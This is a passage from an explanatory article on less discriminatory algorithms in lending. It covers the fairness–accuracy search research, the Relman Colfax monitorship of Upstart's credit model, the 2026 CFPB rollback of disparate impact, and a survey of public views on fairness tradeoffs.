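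Black and colleagues therefore want the law to make companies search for less discriminatory alternatives to their models. In a disparate impact case, a company would have to show that it had made a reasonable search before using its model. Regulators could also require such searches directly. No court had ruled on this idea when they wrote. They think the duty should fall on companies because developers already try many models, whereas a rejected applicant rarely has the data, money or computing power to build even one.

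The claim that a fairer model almost always exists applies to the models companies use, which make many mistakes that could have fallen on different people. It doesn't apply to a model already on the Pareto frontier. Multiplicity also doesn't guarantee a much fairer model, since a hundred equally accurate models could all have nearly the same disparity.

### Which combinations are possible

In *What Constitutes a Less Discriminatory Algorithm?*, Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas work out where the limits are. (Barocas is also one of the authors of *Less Discriminatory Algorithms*.) They measure a model's usefulness to a company as

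utility = recall − λ × false positive rate,

where λ is how much the company minds false positives. If group 1 has the higher base rate, a model with equal selection rates and at least the same utility is possible only if the existing model's utility is no more than

1 − (the smaller of n₁ ÷ n₊ and λ × n₂ ÷ n₋) × difference in base rates.

Here n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the groups, and n₊ and n₋ are the numbers of people with and without the outcome.

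In the school district from the first section, a perfect list would have 40 students from group A and 20 from group B. To equalise the selection rates, the district could leave out 20 future dropouts from group A, which lowers recall by 20 in 60, or add 20 students from group B who don't need help, which raises the false positive rate by 20 in 140. If λ is 1, adding students reduces utility less, from 1 to 0.86. The district's real model has a recall of 67% and a false positive rate of 14%, so its utility is only 0.52. The district therefore couldn't argue that the difference in base rates forces it to choose between equal selection and its current performance.

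But this limit is what someone could achieve if they already knew which students would drop out. With only grades, ages and absences, the district might not be able to build a model that selects the groups equally and has a utility of 0.52. The theorem refutes the excuse that no alternative can exist, but it doesn't show whether anyone can find one.

### Why a gain on past data may not last

A person suing a lender can study the applicants the lender has already judged. Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas show that this makes it too easy to produce a model that only appears to be a less discriminatory alternative. For example, a rule could approve everyone in the lender's old records who repaid, and also everyone who has applied since. It would be perfectly accurate on the old records and have no disparity among the new applicants, but it would be useless for judging the next person who applies.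 No court would accept that rule, but a complex model that has memorised its training data can have the same fault less obviously.

Developers normally guard against this by testing a model on records they have kept aside, but by the time of a lawsuit, both sides may have seen all the records. The new applicants don't provide a full test either, because loans take years to repay and nobody learns whether rejected applicants would have repaid. Laufer and colleagues therefore define a less discriminatory algorithm as one that people can reasonably expect to be at least as accurate in future and to produce significantly less disparity. Courts would have to judge what is reasonable, partly by whether the proposed model is much more complex than the original.

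A court may also have to decide whether to consider data that arrived after the lender chose its model. Suppose two models look identical during development, and the lender picks one more or less at random. A year later, new applications show that the other would have had a smaller gap. If the court is deciding whether the lender did something wrong, Laufer and colleagues think it should use only the data available at the time. If it is deciding which model the lender should use from now on, the later data give better predictions. Laufer and colleagues don't settle which aim should take priority when the two conflict.

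### How hard the search is

Finding the least discriminatory model is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves every case quickly. A lender's decision to approve or reject each type of applicant widens or narrows the gap between groups by a different amount. Finding a set of decisions that eliminates the gap without losing utility is like finding numbers in a long list that add up to an exact target.

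This is a weak excuse for not searching, because Laufer, Raghavan and Barocas also prove that a company can efficiently get as close to the best answer as it likes. If the law required an alternative to be better by some minimum amount, a company whose search had come within that amount of the best answer would be safe. But the proof assumes that the company knows every type of applicant's true probability of repaying, which real lenders have to estimate.

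They also tried a simple search on the Adult census data. They retrained a model up to 100 times, either on a fresh random sample of the training data or with a new random seed, and kept the version with the smallest gap in selection rates on a second set of people. Then they tested it on a third set. The table compares the chosen version with the average of the versions they searched.

| Type of model and search | Change in selection gap | Change in utility | How often the choice was also the fairest on the third set |
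|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, new samples | −4.5 points | −0.011 (could be chance) | 73% |
| Logistic regression, new samples | −1.7 points | −0.019 | 64% |
| Random forest, new seeds | −0.6 points | +0.013 | 30% |
| Random forest, new samples | −1.0 point | +0.012 | 37% |

The random forests became both slightly fairer and slightly more useful, but the gap shrank by one point or less, which would change few decisions. On the German credit data, which cover far fewer people and had little disparity to begin with, the search did not significantly change the gap. A search aimed directly at reducing disparity might do better.

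The last column matters for a company's liability because some scholars have suggested penalising companies that considered a fairer model and rejected it. With random forests, a company that searched in good faith would usually reject a model that later turned out to be fairer.

Neither paper accepts that a company can defend a disparity by citing a general tradeoff between fairness and accuracy, and both support a reasonable search for a model with a smaller disparity before one goes into use. Laufer and colleagues are more cautious about how much such a search will find and whether the improvement will last.

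### The Upstart review

A dispute over the online lending platform Upstart led to a search of this kind on a model already in use. Upstart uses machine learning to decide who gets a personal loan and at what interest rate, and its data include applicants' education. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, reported that Upstart charged otherwise similar applicants more if they had attended certain colleges with mostly Black or Hispanic students. Upstart disputed this. That December it agreed with the Center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund to let a law firm, Relman Colfax, test its model as an independent monitor. Under the agreement, the monitor would look for less discriminatory practices that "maintain" the model's predictiveness (NAACP Legal Defense Fund, 2020). The agreement did not define how much predictiveness could be lost under that standard.

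Before testing began, Upstart had switched from grouping colleges by their students' average entrance-exam scores to grouping them by graduates' incomes. It also adjusted the income figures so that colleges where at least 80% of students belonged to one racial group had the same average as other colleges.

Relman Colfax measured disparity by dividing each group's approval rate by that of a comparison group, such as white applicants for race. If a lender approves 50% of white applicants and 40% of Black applicants, the ratio is 0.8. The monitor treated any ratio below 0.90 as large enough a disparity to investigate, and only the ratio for Black applicants was that low. The public reports don't give the exact ratio. It also doesn't adjust for applicants' credit histories, so it can't show that Upstart broke the law. The monitor says that in its experience it is not unusual for a credit model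 to have a gap of this kind for at least one group.

The monitor looked for alternatives by trying many combinations of the model's features and adjusting its training settings. It ruled out any model that created a large new disparity for another group. Two candidates, Model 2 and Model 4, stood out. Upstart measures performance by an error score that combines the risk of default with the risk of early repayment, which costs investors interest. Lower scores are better.

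| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Error score | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Approval ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, at least 0.90 |
| Loans that applicants accept | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Expected profit for lenders and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Upstart would have earned more in fees from either model because more people would have taken loans, but the lenders and investors who supply the money would have lost profit. The profit estimates treat the predictions of Upstart's existing model as correct, so they probably make the alternatives look worse than they are. Nobody knows how well the people Upstart rejected would have repaid. On a set of older loans, all three models predicted more defaults than occurred.

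Model 2 was as good as the existing model at predicting default alone, as measured by F1, so its extra error must come from somewhere else, most likely from predictions of early repayment. Model 4 was less likely to turn away people who would repay, but it missed more people who would default.

The monitor also tested whether a small loss of accuracy seen in development would persist on later loans. It trained a stand-in for Upstart's model and a fairer alternative on loans made before December 2018. On other loans from the same years, the alternative's error score was 8.9 points worse than the stand-in's. On loans from early 2019, it was only 0.4 points worse, and the alternative did better on two of five portions of the data. This suggests that such differences can disappear as conditions change, but it is a single test, and the monitor had used later data, including the 2019 loans, to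 decide which features to drop from the alternative.

### Does a loss within the margin of uncertainty count?

Relman Colfax would probably have recommended Model 2 if Upstart had not replaced its own model before the analysis was finished. The firm instead asked Upstart to apply the same standard to future models, but the two sides could not agree on it.

The monitor's standard starts from how much the existing model's score varies. To calculate that score, an analyst splits the data into parts, tests the model on each part after training it on the rest, and averages the results. A different set of data would give a slightly different average. The monitor estimated that Upstart's average would fall within 10 points of the reported one about 68% of the time. The monitor reasoned that Upstart had accepted that range when it put the model into use, so a fairer model whose average fell within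 the range would meet the same business need. Model 2 met this standard, but Model 4 did not.

Upstart tests both models on the same parts of the data and looks at the difference. These invented scores show why the two methods can disagree.

| Error score | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Existing model | 480 | 490 | 500 | 510 | 520 | 500 |
| Fairer model | 484 | 495 | 505 | 516 | 525 | 505 |

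The existing model's average is uncertain by about 7 points, so the monitor would accept a fairer model that is 5 points worse. But the fairer model is worse on every part of the data, and the 5-point difference is uncertain by only about 0.3 points. Results vary across the parts because some loans are harder to predict than others, which affects both models alike.

Upstart's method is the better test of whether the fairer model is less accurate, but it doesn't answer the legal question of whether the loss is big enough to matter to the business. The monitor tried to answer that with its range, which is an awkward measure of how much a loss matters because a lender with fewer records would have a wider range and would have to accept a larger loss. The range also depends on how the test is set up. With the 15 or more parts that Upstart uses, it shrinks from 10 points to about 5, which the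 monitor thinks is too narrow. Model 2 falls only just within that smaller range.

Upstart's practice partly supports its position. It usually replaces a model only if the new one is at least 1 point better, so it evidently thinks gains much smaller than 4.8 points can be worthwhile. But the monitor knows of lenders that tolerate a 5% drop in a standard performance measure before they rebuild a model. Such a lender would struggle to argue that a smaller drop is unacceptable when it comes from making the model fairer.

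In Relman Colfax's final report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the monitor concedes that a court might side with Upstart but warns that under Upstart's standard, lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt fairer models. Developers choose the model that scores best on their preferred measure, so almost any alternative will score a little worse. The monitor says that a tradeoff between fairness and accuracy is common in its experience, which seems to contradict the claim that an equally accurate alternative almost always exists. Much of the disagreement is about how close two models' accuracy must be to count as equal. Model 2, for example, is an equally accurate alternative by the monitor's standard but a less accurate one by Upstart's.

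Upstart replied that it needs the most accurate predictions possible because the lenders and investors who fund its loans are highly sensitive to accuracy. Upstart says on its website that it offered its own method of finding alternatives, which it believes could substantially reduce the disparity. The monitor did not check this. In National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*, the company calls the gap in approvals an industry-wide problem that reflects decades of racial inequity, including in credit scores.

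Upstart adopted most of the other recommendations. It now tests for disparate impact before every model update and searches for alternatives whenever a group's approval ratio is below 0.90. It planned to use its newer search method only when the ratio was below 0.80, because of the expense.

### The law in late 2026

Federal agencies have since turned against disparate impact, the legal theory behind the review. In April 2025 President Trump signed an executive order directing them to give its enforcement a low priority. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) then proposed to remove disparate impact from the regulation that implements ECOA. According to Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026), the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the rule as proposed. It published the final rule on 22 April 2026, and the rule took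 effect on 21 July.

ECOA forbids discrimination "on the basis of" race and other characteristics. KPMG's *CFPB Final Rules* (2026) explains that the CFPB now takes this phrase to cover a lender's reasons but not the effects of its actions. Courts may read the statute differently, and Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026) calls the outcome unclear. On 29 October the National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued to overturn the changes (Rouzer, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, 2026). This is the second such suit, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

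The executive order and the new rule don't repeal any statute. Congress wrote the disparate impact test into employment law, and the Supreme Court accepted it for housing in 2015, so people can still bring their own cases over jobs, rentals and mortgages. Disparate impact claims are weakest for personal loans like Upstart's, which usually fall under ECOA alone.

States can also set their own disparate impact rules, as New Jersey has done. In September 2026, the Mortgage Bankers Association asked a federal court to block New Jersey's rule. The association argues that the rule pushes lenders towards race-conscious choices that federal law forbids (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*).

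That argument points to a limit on how companies may make their models fairer. With few exceptions, a US lender can't use race or sex in a credit model. It also can't use a close proxy, which is a feature that predicts repayment only or mainly because it reveals the applicant's race or sex. Lenders therefore mostly can't set separate thresholds for each group, the method that worked best in the four public programmes. A search like the monitor's avoids this restriction because it uses race to compare models but not to score applicants. Critics can still object that choosing between models by their effect on racial groups is itself race-conscious.

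ECOA allows special purpose credit programmes, which offer credit to disadvantaged groups that would otherwise struggle to get it. During the review, Upstart proposed one that would have lowered interest rates based on applicants' neighbourhoods, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it. The new federal rule makes such programmes much harder to run. For-profit lenders may no longer use certain protected characteristics to decide who qualifies (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The bureau also withdrew its earlier guidance on setting up these programmes (PYMNTS, *CFPB Revokes Lending Guidance for Disadvantaged Borrowers*, 2026).

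### What people say they would accept

In *People can change, and patterns can be broken*, Bosri, Lorimer and colleagues (2026) surveyed 777 US residents through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They randomly assigned each person to one of four situations: prison sentencing, health insurance, mortgages or hiring. Each person then answered one of two sets of questions about tradeoffs, and only one set covered fairness and accuracy.

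The question described an automated system that might favour brunettes, and offered four choices: strong favouritism but otherwise correct results, moderate favouritism with slight errors, slight favouritism with moderate errors, or no favouritism but "highly incorrect" results.

| Situation | Chose strong favouritism, otherwise correct | Chose moderate favouritism, slight errors | Total on the accuracy side |
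|---|---|---|---|
| Prison sentencing | 45% | 35% | 80% |
| Health insurance | 45% | 33% | 78% |
| Mortgages | 43% | 32% | 75% |
| Hiring | 37% | 31% | 68% |

The differences between the four situations could be due to chance. Many people said that wrong results are themselves unfair, because a safe borrower charged too much interest has been treated unjustly. Some thought favouring one group was less harmful than penalising one, and others said a system biased towards a few people would at least be right about everybody else.

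The same people still cared about fairness. When choosing fairness meant accepting a risk that an employee could work out whose sensitive data had trained the system, 76% of those asked about hiring and 63% of those asked about prison sentences chose fairness. In the mortgage and insurance situations, most chose privacy.

The wording probably made favouritism easier to accept. Brunettes have no history of exclusion from jobs or loans, and Bosri and colleagues chose "favors" over a harsher word so that people would feel freer to answer honestly. They acknowledge that other wording might have produced different answers. They also left out a neutral option after a trial run. The participants were not a representative sample of Americans, and 12% said they worked in machine learning.

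The survey's choices were also much starker than those most organisations face. Respondents could remove the favouritism completely only by accepting a highly incorrect system, whereas the tests on the four public programmes nearly equalised recall with almost no change in precision. The survey didn't include the choice that Upstart and its monitor disagreed about, which was whether to accept a barely noticeable loss of accuracy to narrow a racial gap in loan approvals.
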